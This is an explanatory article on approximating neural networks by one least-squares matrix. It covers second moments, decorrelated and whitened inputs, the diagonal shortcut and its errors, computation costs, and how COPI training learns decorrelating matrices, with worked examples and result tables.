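# Approximating a Neural Network by One Matrix: Least Squares, Decorrelated Activations, Feature Visualisation and Compression

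## What does it mean to approximate a neural network by one matrix?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, for example the brightness of each pixel in an image into a score for each possible label. The function is nonlinear and usually has many parameters. Approximating it by one matrix means finding a table of numbers, B, such that multiplying an input x by B gives nearly the same result as the network's output for x. The entries of B show how strongly each input counts towards each output, and applying B takes one matrix multiplication. Researchers have therefore used such matrices both to study what networks respond to and to replace parts of them with something smaller.

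Networks consist of layers. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, whose entries come from training, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each of the resulting numbers:

y = φ(Wx)

A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output of each layer is the input of the next, so a three-layer network computes φ(W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x))). Without φ, a network of any depth would equal one matrix exactly, because multiplying by W₁ and then by W₂ is the same as multiplying once by the product W₂W₁. Because φ is nonlinear, B can in general only approximate the network.

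A single matrix can be much smaller than the network it approximates. *Constrained Parameter Inference as a Principle for Learning* (Ahmad, Schrader and van Gerven, 2022) trains a five-layer network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network passes 784 pixel values through four hidden layers of 500 units each to ten outputs, one per digit. Its weight matrices hold about 1.15 million numbers, while a single matrix from the pixels to the outputs holds 7,840.

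### Second moments and decorrelation

The best matrix depends on how the inputs vary together. The covariance of two inputs is the average of their product after subtracting each input's mean over the dataset, and an input's covariance with itself is its variance. The second-moment matrix Σ leaves out the subtraction, so its entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ over the data. This is written Σ = ⟨xxᵀ⟩, where the angle brackets mean the average. When every input has mean zero, Σ equals the covariance matrix. Papers on decorrelation often call Σ the "correlation" matrix. Offergeld and Ahmad (2024) do so for ease of discussion in *Correlations Are Ruining Your Gradient Descent*, and point out that a true correlation would require centring and normalising the data first.

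Four samples of two inputs are enough to illustrate the terms. The last two columns contain the sum and difference of the inputs.

| Sample | x₁ | x₂ | u = x₁ + x₂ | v = x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Both x₁ and x₂ have mean zero and variance 2.5, and their average product is 1.5, so Σ has 2.5 on its diagonal and 1.5 off it. The sum u and the difference v have average squares of 8 and 2, and their average product is zero. *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation* (Dalm, Offergeld and colleagues, 2024) defines inputs as decorrelated when Σ is diagonal and whitened when Σ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. So u and v are decorrelated but not whitened. Dividing u by √8 and v by √2 whitens them. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which turns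 x₁ and x₂ into u and v, is a decorrelating matrix, R.

Rescaling alone cannot replace R, because it leaves x₁ and x₂ correlated. Dividing both by √2.5 gives each a variance of one, but their average product is then 0.6 rather than zero. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) makes this point about standardising in general. It also shows that infinitely many matrices whiten the same data, because whitened data stay white under any rotation.

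Two inputs count as decorrelated here only if the average of their raw product is zero. Two statistically independent inputs that both have mean 1 have zero covariance, but their average product is 1, so they do not count as decorrelated.

### The least-squares matrix

Let f(x) be the output of the network, or of the consecutive layers that the matrix B will replace. Given N inputs and the N outputs that f produces from them, the problem is to find the B that makes Bx as close as possible to f(x). The dataset's labels are not used, because the target is the network's output, whether or not it is correct.

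Write the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y. Least squares measures the total error as the sum of squared differences:

E(B) = Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Bxᵢ‖² = ‖Y − BX‖²

(Here Σᵢ is an ordinary sum over samples.) The error is a bowl-shaped function of the entries of B, so its lowest point is where the derivative vanishes:

−2(Y − BX)Xᵀ = 0

BXXᵀ = YXᵀ

B = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

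This formula is a closed form, meaning it gives the answer directly, with no step-by-step training. Dividing both factors by N turns them into averages, and the formula becomes B = ⟨yxᵀ⟩Σ⁻¹.

The factor ⟨yxᵀ⟩ contains the average product of each output with each input. By itself, it is misleading when the inputs are correlated. Suppose a network's output on the four samples is x₁. The average product of the output with x₁ is 2.5, but its average product with x₂ is 1.5, even though x₂ has no effect on the output. Multiplying (2.5, 1.5) by Σ⁻¹ gives (1, 0), the correct coefficients of x₁ and x₂. The inverse removes the contribution that x₂ appears to make only because it is correlated with x₁.

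Σ has no inverse if one pixel is black in every image or one input is an exact copy of another, and near-copies make the calculation sensitive to small numerical errors. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) studies the feedforward block of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The block processes each token, or piece of text, separately through a nonlinear hidden layer. Inputs to these blocks typically have condition numbers (the ratio of a matrix's largest stretch to its smallest) of ten million to a hundred million. The paper's fitting procedure uses a common remedy, adding a small constant to the squared singular values of the input data before dividing by them, so that the smallest ones don't make the result extremely large.

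A matrix alone also maps an input of all zeros to an output of all zeros, which a network need not do. Adding a constant vector b, called an intercept, removes this restriction, and the approximation becomes Bx + b. One way to find b is to append a 1 to every input and fit as before; the extra column of the enlarged matrix is b. Dalm and colleagues treat the constants inside a network's layers in the same way, as weights on a fixed input. The other way is to subtract the means from the inputs and outputs, fit B to the results, and set b = ȳ − Bx̄, where x̄ and ȳ are the mean input and output. Belrose and Rigg (2025) use this second form in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, with covariances in place of second moments. Both methods give the same B and b. Strictly, a map with an intercept is affine, not linear, but most of the literature calls both linear.

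A single ReLU unit, f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂), shows what the fit does to a nonlinearity. Its outputs on the four samples are 4, 0, 0 and 0. Least squares gives B = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 1, which predicts 3, −1, 1 and 1. The fit replaces the ReLU, whose slope in x₁ + x₂ is 0 below zero and 1 above it, with a straight line of slope 0.5.

The residual, r(x) = f(x) − Bx − b, is the part of the network's output that the affine map misses. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) splits a feedforward block this way, into its best affine map plus a residual. The network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same residual, which means the residual is not random noise. By the first line of the derivation, the product of the residual with every input coordinate averages to zero over the data used for the fit, and no other matrix would give a smaller mean squared residual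 on that data.

The usual score for the fit is R², the share of the outputs' variance that the approximation predicts. With ŷᵢ for the prediction on sample i,

R² = 1 − Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²

R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for always predicting the mean output. For the ReLU unit, the squared residuals add up to 4 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 12, so R² is 2/3. Leaving out the intercept halves it to 1/3. Whipp computes R² on held-out data (samples not used in the fit) and calls 1 − R² the residual nonlinearity. Belrose and Rigg call this the fraction of variance unexplained. Because the sums run over all outputs, a few outputs with very large variance can dominate R², so Whipp also reports the median R² across individual outputs.

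R² depends on the dataset as well as the network. If we drop the second sample, (−2, −2), the same ReLU unit is exactly linear on the remaining three samples. B = (1, 1) with no intercept reproduces their outputs, so R² is 1.

### Tangents, local surrogates and dataset-wide fits

The phrase "linear approximation" has at least three meanings in work on neural networks, and they can give quite different matrices for the same network.

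In calculus, approximating a network f by one matrix means taking its tangent at an input. The matrix is the Jacobian, which contains the partial derivative of every output with respect to every input and describes how the output changes for very small changes around that point. For the ReLU unit above, the Jacobian is (1, 1) where x₁ + x₂ is positive and (0, 0) where it is negative.

In a ReLU network whose layers have no added constants, multiplying the Jacobian at an input by that input reproduces the network's output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, builds on this observation from image denoising. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce a transformer's output, so Golden freezes the nonlinear factors at their values for one particular text and differentiates only what is left. The resulting matrices reproduce the model's output with a relative error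 of about one in a million, but only for that text. They fail even for inputs close to it, so every new text needs a new set. A language model can therefore be "linear" in Golden's sense even when no single matrix comes close to describing it.

In the literature on explaining individual decisions, the phrase usually means a local surrogate, a simple model fitted around one input. The best-known method is LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain why a classifier gave a photograph a certain label, LIME greys out random patches, records the classifier's output for each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. This is also least squares, but over variations on one input. Explaining one prediction by Google's Inception image classifier took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and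 colleagues warn that features that matter around one input may not matter globally, and vice versa. Dao and Lee (2020) use LIME as their example of linear approximation in their survey of the field, *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, so readers who know that literature may well expect a local approximation.

The linear approximation matrix B is a single matrix used for every input, fitted to the whole dataset with each sample counting equally. It need not match the network's behaviour around any particular input. For example, the fitted (0.5, 0.5) for the ReLU unit is not its tangent anywhere.

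There is still a close link between B and the tangents. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in many dimensions), the B of the fit with an intercept is exactly the average of the Jacobians over that distribution. The reason is Stein's lemma, an identity which Belrose and Rigg use to compute the fit for a network with one hidden layer from its weights and the mean and covariance of the inputs, without running any samples. For a unit that receives the weighted sum h, the lemma gives

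Cov(φ(h), xⱼ) = Cov(h, xⱼ) · E[φ′(h)]

where φ′ is the slope of φ and E is the average over the distribution. In B, each of the unit's weights therefore appears multiplied by the average slope of φ. A ReLU unit that is active on half of the inputs contributes half of each weight. Real data are rarely Gaussian, so outside that case the average-tangent reading is a guide to B and not an identity.

Anyone who can record a network's inputs and outputs can compute B, but inverting Σ is difficult when the network has many inputs. Ahmad and colleagues' training method, constrained parameter inference (COPI), makes this easier by keeping the inputs to every layer decorrelated. Σ is then diagonal, so inverting it takes only one division per input. They used this on their MNIST networks to draw pictures of what units deep in the network respond to, and to replace up to three hidden layers with a single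 matrix without retraining the remaining layers.

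## Why do decorrelated inputs remove the matrix inverse, and what does that save?

The least-squares matrix is B = ⟨yxᵀ⟩Σ⁻¹. Inverting Σ is hard work in general, but the inverse of a diagonal matrix is just another diagonal matrix, with each entry replaced by its reciprocal. So when the inputs are decorrelated, the coefficient of input j in the prediction of output i is

Bᵢⱼ = ⟨yᵢxⱼ⟩ / ⟨xⱼ²⟩

The formula involves no input other than xⱼ. It also gives the best coefficient for predicting yᵢ from xⱼ alone, because the error ⟨(yᵢ − bxⱼ)²⟩ is lowest where b⟨xⱼ²⟩ = ⟨yᵢxⱼ⟩. One joint regression on M inputs therefore splits into M regressions on one input each. Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, points out the same split for any regression with uncorrelated inputs.

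Expanding the squared error for a single output y shows where the inputs interact (Σⱼ is again an ordinary sum):

⟨(y − Σⱼ bⱼxⱼ)²⟩ = ⟨y²⟩ − 2 Σⱼ bⱼ⟨yxⱼ⟩ + Σⱼ bⱼ²⟨xⱼ²⟩ + Σⱼ≠ₖ bⱼbₖ⟨xⱼxₖ⟩

Two different coefficients appear together only in the last term, and decorrelation makes that term zero. The best value of bⱼ then doesn't depend on the other coefficients or on which other inputs are in the fit. Each input xⱼ lowers the mean squared error by ⟨yxⱼ⟩²/⟨xⱼ²⟩, regardless of the other inputs.

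Ahmad and colleagues write the shortcut for a whole dataset as

B = YXᵀC

where C is a diagonal matrix with one number per input, the reciprocal of that input's sum of squares over the samples. An input that is zero on every sample needs an exception, because its reciprocal does not exist. Its coefficient makes no difference to the predictions, so zero is a sensible choice. Exact copies end up in the same place: subtracting the original from its copy decorrelates the two and leaves an input that is always zero. Near-copies leave an input with a tiny variance, and dividing by tiny variances magnifies numerical errors much as inverting a nearly singular Σ does.

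### What goes wrong with correlated inputs

Take two inputs with mean zero and variance one whose average product is 0.5, and a network that computes y = 2x₁. Then

Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

The average product of the output with x₁ is 2, and with x₂ it is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Both diagonal entries of Σ are 1, so the shortcut leaves these numbers as they are and gives the coefficients [2, 1]. The coefficient of x₂ should be zero. The full formula gets this right:

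Σ⁻¹ = [[4/3, −2/3], [−2/3, 4/3]]

[2, 1] Σ⁻¹ = [8/3 − 2/3, −4/3 + 4/3] = [2, 0]

Predicting 2x₁ + x₂ instead of 2x₁ gives a mean squared error of 1, against an output variance of 4, so R² falls from 1 to 0.75. The error grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose there are M inputs of variance one, every pair has an average product of 0.5, and the network returns x₁. The shortcut gives x₁ the correct coefficient of 1 but gives each of the others a coefficient of 0.5, so the mean squared error is M(M − 1)/8. With ten inputs it is 11.25, whereas predicting zero for every sample would give an error of 1.

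Statisticians call this shortcut marginal regression, and they have used it on correlated inputs for a different purpose, to choose which inputs matter. *Revisiting Marginal Regression* (Genovese, Jin and Wasserman, 2009) compares it with the lasso, a form of least squares that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. For N samples and M inputs, marginal regression needs on the order of NM operations, while a standard algorithm for the lasso needs on the order of NM² + M³.

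For noise-free linear data with inputs scaled to the same size, marginal regression returns Σβ when the true coefficients are β. Genovese and colleagues prove that whenever Σ is positive definite and not diagonal, some β with no zero entries makes at least one entry of Σβ exactly zero. In the two-input example, if y = x₁ − 2x₂, the average product of y with x₁ is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so marginal regression gives x₁ a coefficient of zero although the output depends on it.

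Genovese and colleagues warn against reading too much into this theorem, since anyone with the data can check whether any of the average products is actually zero. They also found that marginal regression and the lasso often select inputs about equally well in simulations, and that marginal regression better tolerates inputs that are nearly copies of each other. But selecting inputs only requires the important ones to stand out, whereas a linear approximation matrix has to have the right values, so its inputs do need to be decorrelated.

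### Decorrelating first and mapping back

In the two-input example, the best prediction of x₂ from x₁ is 0.5x₁. Replace x₂ by what this prediction misses:

z₁ = x₁

z₂ = x₂ − 0.5x₁

The average product of z₁ and z₂ is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the average square of z₂ is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. For y = 2x₁, the average product of y and z₂ is zero, so the shortcut correctly gives [2, 0]. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) use this construction to explain regression with several inputs in *Elements of Statistical Learning*. They regress x₂ on x₁, keep the residual, and regress y on that residual to get the coefficient of x₂.

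The coefficients now belong to z₁ and z₂, which matters as soon as the output depends on x₂. For y = x₁ − 2x₂ the shortcut gives 0 for z₁ and −1.5/0.75 = −2 for z₂. This is correct, because x₁ − 2x₂ is the same function as −2z₂, but it would be a mistake to conclude that x₁ has no effect. To recover the coefficients of the original inputs, multiply by the decorrelating matrix:

R = [[1, 0], [−0.5, 1]]

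BR = [0, −2] R = [1, −2]

The same steps work when the function is nonlinear. Take the ReLU unit max(0, x₁ + x₂) on the four samples used earlier, where the decorrelated inputs were the sum u and the difference v. The average product of the unit's output with u is 4 and the average square of u is 8, so the coefficient of u is 0.5. The average product with v is zero, so the coefficient of v is 0. Multiplying [0.5, 0] by R, whose rows were (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives slopes of (0.5, 0.5) for the original inputs, the same as the direct fit.

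In general, let z = Rx be the decorrelated inputs and Λ their diagonal second-moment matrix. If R is invertible, every linear function of x is also a linear function of z, so the best fit is the same function in either form. Writing it out for the original inputs gives

BR = ⟨yzᵀ⟩Λ⁻¹R = ⟨yxᵀ⟩RᵀΛ⁻¹R

This has to equal ⟨yxᵀ⟩Σ⁻¹ for every possible output, which means that

Σ⁻¹ = RᵀΛ⁻¹R

So the decorrelating matrix R already contains the inverse, in factored form. The shortcut needs no matrix inversion at the end because computing R has already done the equivalent work. R appears twice, and Shalizi explains the two copies for whitening, where Λ is the identity matrix. One decorrelates the inputs before they are compared with the output, and the other decorrelates the inputs used for prediction. Offergeld and Ahmad use the same factorisation during training. Once their decorrelating matrix whitens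 a layer's inputs, multiplying its transpose by the matrix itself gives Σ⁻¹, which they use to correct the gradient without inverting a matrix.

### The error when decorrelation is imperfect

A learned R usually leaves some correlation behind. Split the second-moment matrix of the supposedly decorrelated inputs into its diagonal D and its off-diagonal part E, so that Σ = D + E. Call the shortcut's result S:

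S = ⟨yxᵀ⟩D⁻¹

The true least-squares matrix satisfies ⟨yxᵀ⟩ = BΣ, whether or not the network is linear. Substituting this gives

S = B(D + E)D⁻¹ = B + BED⁻¹

The shortcut's error is therefore exactly BED⁻¹, however large E is. In the two-input example, D is the identity, E has 0.5 in both off-diagonal positions, and B is [2, 0]. The error is then [0, 1], the difference between the shortcut's [2, 1] and the correct [2, 0]. For y = x₁ − 2x₂, the error is [−1, 0.5], so the shortcut gives [0, −1.5] instead of the correct [1, −2].

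For a single coefficient, the formula reads

Sᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ = Σₖ≠ⱼ Bᵢₖ⟨xₖxⱼ⟩ / ⟨xⱼ²⟩

Each term is the coefficient of another input k, multiplied by the slope from regressing xₖ on xⱼ. A regression on xⱼ alone attributes to xⱼ part of the effect of every input correlated with it, which econometricians call omitted-variable bias.

Small remaining correlations can add up, because each estimated coefficient includes an error term from every other input. Suppose each of 784 inputs has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1, and every pair has an average product of 0.01. The errors all have the same sign, so each coefficient comes out as 8.83 instead of 1. If the signs of the correlations are random, most of the errors cancel and a typical coefficient is off by about 0.28.

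Some of this error remains even with independent inputs, because the average product of two inputs over a finite sample is not exactly zero. With 60,000 samples it is typically about 0.004 in size, and 783 such terms with random signs put each coefficient off by about 0.11. The full formula uses the products observed in the sample, so it would recover the coefficients of a linear function exactly.

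Dividing by ⟨xⱼ²⟩ makes the error from any remaining correlations larger for inputs with a small variance. Suppose input j has variance 0.01, another input has variance 1 and coefficient 2, and the average product of the two inputs is 0.005. Their correlation is only 0.05, but the error in input j's coefficient is 2 × 0.005/0.01 = 1. Ahmad and colleagues' decorrelation objective penalises the squared products without dividing by the variances, so it can be close to zero while an error like this remains.

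Input j is small, so an error of 1 in its coefficient adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error of the predictions, which would hardly matter if the matrix replaced a layer. But a picture made from the coefficients would show a strong response to an input that may have no effect.

Checking how well the inputs are decorrelated requires computing E. On the full dataset, this means forming XXᵀ, the matrix that the shortcut was supposed to avoid. Computing E on a random tenth of the samples gives a rough check with a tenth of the computation.

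### Inputs with non-zero means

The derivation needs a diagonal second-moment matrix. A diagonal covariance matrix is enough only if the means are zero, because the two differ by the products of the means:

⟨xⱼxₖ⟩ = Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) + μⱼμₖ

The earlier example of this mismatch had two independent inputs with mean 1. If each has variance 1 and y = 2x₁ again, then Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The average products of the inputs with the output are 4 and 2, and dividing by 2 gives [2, 1]. This is the same wrong answer as before, although these inputs are uncorrelated in the ordinary sense.

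Subtracting the means before fitting solves the problem. The output's covariances with the two inputs are then 2 and 0, and both inputs have variance 1, so the coefficients are [2, 0]. A fit with an intercept gives the same coefficients.

Inputs can also have a zero average product but a non-zero covariance. Suppose two inputs each equal 1 on a separate quarter of the samples and 0 elsewhere. Their average product is zero, so the shortcut on the raw values is correct, and for y = x₁ it gives [1, 0]. But both means are 0.25, so the covariance is −0.0625, and dividing covariances by variances gives [1, −1/3], which is wrong. These inputs therefore count as decorrelated only for a fit without an intercept.

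Both cases follow from treating the intercept as the coefficient of an extra input that always equals 1. The average product of this constant and any original input is that input's mean. The enlarged second-moment matrix is therefore diagonal only if the original matrix is diagonal and every original input has mean zero.

Ahmad and colleagues call the removal of means "a natural outcome of our decorrelation". This is nearly true for wide layers. Let s be the sum of μⱼ²/⟨xⱼ²⟩ over all inputs. If the inputs are decorrelated and each input j is given the weight μⱼ/⟨xⱼ²⟩, the mean and mean square of their weighted sum both equal s. The variance of the weighted sum, s − s², can't be negative, so s is at most 1. With 784 decorrelated inputs, the mean therefore accounts for at most 1/784 of an input's mean square on average.

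R alone cannot remove the means, though, because an invertible matrix cannot turn a non-zero vector into zero. It can only redistribute the means, and a single decorrelated input could even carry nearly all of s. Anyone who wants a fit with an intercept should subtract the means before decorrelating, or include the constant among the inputs.

### Counting the operations

The table shows how much work the shortcut saves on a problem of the size that Ahmad and colleagues studied. MNIST has N = 60,000 training images with M = 784 pixels each, and a hidden layer of their network has K = 500 units. The table counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. The lecture slides *QR factorization* count them separately, which doubles the figures for the matrix products.

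| Step | Operations | For this problem | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form YXᵀ | NMK | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | both |
| Form XXᵀ | NM² | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | full formula |
| Invert XXᵀ | M³ | 4.8 × 10⁸ | full formula |
| Multiply YXᵀ by the inverse | KM² | 3.1 × 10⁸ | full formula |
| Sum the squares of each input | NM | 4.7 × 10⁷ | shortcut |

The full formula takes about 6.1 × 10¹⁰ operations, about 2.6 times as many as the shortcut's 2.4 × 10¹⁰. Computing the inverse accounts for less than one per cent of the full formula's operations, so almost all of the saving comes from not forming XXᵀ.

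The full formula takes fewer operations when implemented carefully. XXᵀ is symmetric, so computing half of it is enough. The textbook section *Solving the normal equations* also replaces the inverse with a Cholesky factorisation, which writes the matrix as a lower triangular matrix times its transpose. This takes about M³/6 operations, plus about M² for each output. With both improvements, the full calculation takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ operations, only 1.8 times as many as the shortcut.

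Ignoring the small terms, the ratio is 1 + M/K, so the shortcut saves most when there are few outputs. XXᵀ and its inverse also need to be calculated only once for all layers fitted from the same inputs, because only Y changes. The savings below are for Ahmad and colleagues' seven-layer MNIST network, which has six hidden layers of 500 units and ten outputs.

| Outputs fitted from the pixels | K | Saving over the plain formula | Saving over the careful version |
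|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digit scores | 10 | 73-fold | 37-fold |
| One hidden layer | 500 | 2.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| All seven layers | 3,010 | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |

Even the 73-fold saving is small in absolute terms, because a processor that performs a trillion additions or multiplications per second would compute the plain formula with ten outputs in less than a tenth of a second.

These counts also assume that the decorrelated inputs are already available. Computing them from the raw pixels means multiplying every image by R, which takes NM² operations, as many as forming XXᵀ without using its symmetry. A COPI network does this multiplication in its ordinary forward pass, so the decorrelated inputs can be recorded there. Other decorrelated networks may skip it. Dalm and colleagues merge W and R into a single matrix A = WR, because multiplying a large batch of data once takes less computation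 than multiplying it twice, and they keep only A when training ends. This saves time and memory, but the network then never produces the decorrelated inputs, and they can't be computed without R.

Someone who has kept R can avoid the extra computation by multiplying in a different order. Multiplying the outputs by the raw inputs first takes NMK operations, and multiplying the result by Rᵀ, Λ⁻¹ and R takes only about 2KM² more. This requires Λ, the average squares of the decorrelated inputs, from training. If the inputs are whitened, Λ is the identity and doesn't need to be saved.

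### When is the inverse prohibitive?

Inverting XXᵀ is clearly not prohibitive at 784 inputs, though Ahmad and colleagues justify the shortcut by saying that the inverse "can be prohibitive for large matrices". The work of inverting XXᵀ grows with the cube of M, the number of inputs. But XXᵀ has an inverse only if N, the number of samples, is at least M, which makes NM² at least M³. By these counts, forming an invertible XXᵀ always takes at least as much work as inverting it.

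Colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Dalm and colleagues use, have 150,528 inputs. The matrix XXᵀ then has about 23 billion entries, which fill 91 gigabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. Forming it from the 1.28 million ImageNet images they train on takes 8.5 times as many, so it is fair to call the computation "prohibitive" for most users.

But R also has 150,528 rows and columns, so it needs the same 91 gigabytes, and training has to update it repeatedly. Dalm and colleagues judged it impractical to use a decorrelating matrix for the entire input of a large convolutional layer, so they decorrelate small image patches instead. A patch of 3 by 3 positions with 64 channels has 576 values, so its R has about 330,000 entries.

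Decorrelating values only within each patch makes training practical, but the shortcut requires a diagonal second-moment matrix. Values in different patches can still be correlated, so the matrix for the whole image is not diagonal. The shortcut remains valid for predictions from a single patch. For a matrix from the whole image to a deep layer, the error term BED⁻¹ returns, where E contains all the correlations between patches.

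So the inverse requires too much computation while a full R remains practical in only a limited range of problems, mostly those where R already exists for another reason.

### Who pays for the decorrelation?

A network trained in the ordinary way has correlated inputs at every layer, so using the shortcut requires decorrelating them afterwards. The usual method is an eigendecomposition, which writes Σ as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are orthogonal and Λ is diagonal. Setting R = Uᵀ gives decorrelated inputs with the variances in Λ. But this requires Σ, so XXᵀ still has to be computed, and the decomposition takes on the order of M³ operations, like the inverse, so this method only moves the computation to an earlier step.

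The Cholesky method does much the same thing implicitly. In the two-input example, it factors Σ using the lower triangular matrix [[1, 0], [0.5, 1]] and a rescaling. The inverse of that triangular matrix is [[1, 0], [−0.5, 1]], the same R that replaced x₂ by x₂ − 0.5x₁. A standard least-squares solver therefore already decorrelates the inputs, so there is no reason to do it separately for an ordinary network.

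Training with decorrelation spreads the computation over many small updates. In COPI, each image requires one multiplication by R and roughly two more calculations of the same size to update R, so a single pass through MNIST takes about 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations for the pixel layer alone. That is three times as many as forming XXᵀ once, and Ahmad and colleagues trained some of their MNIST networks for 100 passes. This would be far too much computation if the only aim were to find B.

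The measured overheads vary widely. Dalm and colleagues report 13 per cent more time per pass for an 18-layer image network when they used only a tenth of each batch to update R. They also found that the overhead grows with network size. For a smaller convolutional network, Offergeld and Ahmad measured 17.6 seconds per pass with decorrelation and 4.0 seconds without it, using code they had not optimised for speed.

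The shortcut is worthwhile only if this extra work has another benefit. It did for Dalm and colleagues, whose network reached its best test accuracy after 2.3 hours, while ordinary training took 3.7 hours to reach a slightly lower peak. For a network trained this way, the faster training has already justified computing R, and the linear approximation takes little more computation than the product YXᵀ. For any other network, the full formula takes less computation than the shortcut.

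## How can a network be trained so that its activations are decorrelated?

A COPI network has two matrices in every layer instead of one. Write y for the output of the previous layer, or for the pixels in the case of the first layer. The network multiplies y by a square decorrelating matrix R, and only then by the weights W:

x = Ry

a = Wx

Here x now stands for the decorrelated input. The layer applies its nonlinear function to a, and the next layer's R decorrelates the result. Training has to learn R and W together, because the correlations between hidden units change whenever the weights before them change. Ahmad and colleagues give each matrix its own update rule, and neither rule contains a matrix inverse.

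### Learning the decorrelating matrix

For a single sample, input i incurs the penalty

ℓᵢ = ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (xᵢxⱼ)²

The derivative of ℓᵢ with respect to xᵢ is the sum of xᵢxⱼ² over all the other inputs. For all inputs at once, this is (xxᵀ − diag(x²))x, where diag(x²) is a diagonal matrix of the squared inputs. A small step downhill subtracts η times this vector from x, where η is the learning rate. Since x = Ry, the same step can be made by changing R instead of x. Averaged over the data, the rule is

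R ← R − η(⟨xxᵀ⟩ − diag⟨x²⟩)R

The bracket is E, defined earlier as the off-diagonal part of the second-moment matrix of x, so the rule is R ← R − ηER. A single sample's penalty is rarely zero, because xᵢxⱼ is non-zero whenever xᵢ and xⱼ are both non-zero. But the rule averages these products over samples, so positive and negative values cancel, and R stops changing once every average is zero.

Take the two inputs with variance one and an average product of 0.5, and start from R = I with η = 0.1. The first update gives

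R = I − 0.1 × [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]] = [[1, −0.05], [−0.05, 1]]

and the second-moment matrix of the new x is

RΣRᵀ = [[0.953, 0.401], [0.401, 0.953]]

The average product has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.40, and after ten updates it is about 0.07. R eventually settles near [[1.03, −0.28], [−0.28, 1.03]], which subtracts a little of each input from the other.

The rule removes correlations without setting every x to zero, which would also remove them. E has zeros on its diagonal, so a small update leaves the determinant of R almost unchanged, and R can't shrink in every direction at once. In the example, both variances settle at about 0.86.

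Ahmad and colleagues' rule differentiates with respect to x, although the aim is to change R. They justify this with a small experiment on data from a 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution with a random covariance matrix. They multiplied R by various constants and divided the data by the same constants, which left x unchanged. One update of their rule reduced the penalty equally at every scale. The full gradient with respect to R and an older "anti-Hebbian" rule, which subtracts ηE from R, gave reductions that depended on the scale.

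COPI's rule turns x into (I − ηE)x, which depends only on x, while the anti-Hebbian rule turns it into x − ηEy, which also depends on the size of the raw data y. Ahmad and colleagues need decorrelation to happen at a predictable speed because R has to adapt quickly enough to follow changes in W.

### Learning the weights

The rule for W comes from an assumption about biology. In backpropagation, the standard way to train networks, an error signal δ tells each unit how its activation a should change to reduce the loss, and the weights change in proportion to δxᵀ. Ahmad and colleagues assume that a connection can't observe δ separately. It can observe only a target state t, in which activation and error are already added together:

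t = a + αδ

Here α is a constant called the gain. The weight rule is

W ← W + η(⟨txᵀ⟩ − W diag⟨x²⟩)

The first term strengthens a weight when its input and the target state are active together. The second term makes the weight decay in proportion to the mean square of its input. For one weight and one sample, the change is η(tᵢxⱼ − wᵢⱼxⱼ²), which depends only on the weight and the two units it connects.

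Substituting t = Wx + αδ shows what the decay is for:

⟨txᵀ⟩ − W diag⟨x²⟩ = α⟨δxᵀ⟩ + WE

If the inputs are decorrelated, E is zero and only the ordinary backpropagation update remains, with a learning rate of ηα. Ahmad and colleagues set η to 0.0001 and α to 1,000, for an effective rate of 0.1. If the inputs are correlated, the extra term WE changes the weights in directions unrelated to the error. With a fixed non-zero E, this term alone would make the weights grow without limit along some directions.

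For this reason, Ahmad and colleagues update only R during the first pass through the data, then apply both rules to every batch of 50 images.

When the weights stop changing on average, the two terms of the weight rule are equal, so

W = ⟨txᵀ⟩ diag(⟨x²⟩)⁻¹

This is the diagonal shortcut for least squares, with the target state in place of the network's output. Every weight matrix in a fully trained COPI network is therefore a regression of target states on decorrelated inputs. The targets change during training because t contains the layer's own activation. With decorrelated inputs, the condition reduces to ⟨δxᵀ⟩ = 0, which is also where gradient descent would stop.

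The error signal doesn't have to come from backpropagation. Ahmad and colleagues also tried feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random matrices. In a "bio" variant of COPI, they changed the rule for R so that it also uses only information available at each connection.

### The 2022 training results

Ahmad and colleagues tested COPI on two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the second of which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They used fully connected networks, with seven layers for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10, and compared COPI with backpropagation using Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight. The table gives the peak test accuracy, averaged over five networks, and, in brackets, the number of epochs (passes through the data) needed to reach 99 per cent of that peak.

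| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with Adam | 98.4% (5) | 56.2% (36) |
| Backpropagation with decorrelated inputs | 98.1% (3) | 56.2% (8) |
| COPI | 98.3% (3) | 57.3% (10) |
| COPI, bio variant | 98.4% (3) | 57.3% (9) |
| COPI with feedback alignment | 97.4% (4) | 52.1% (6) |

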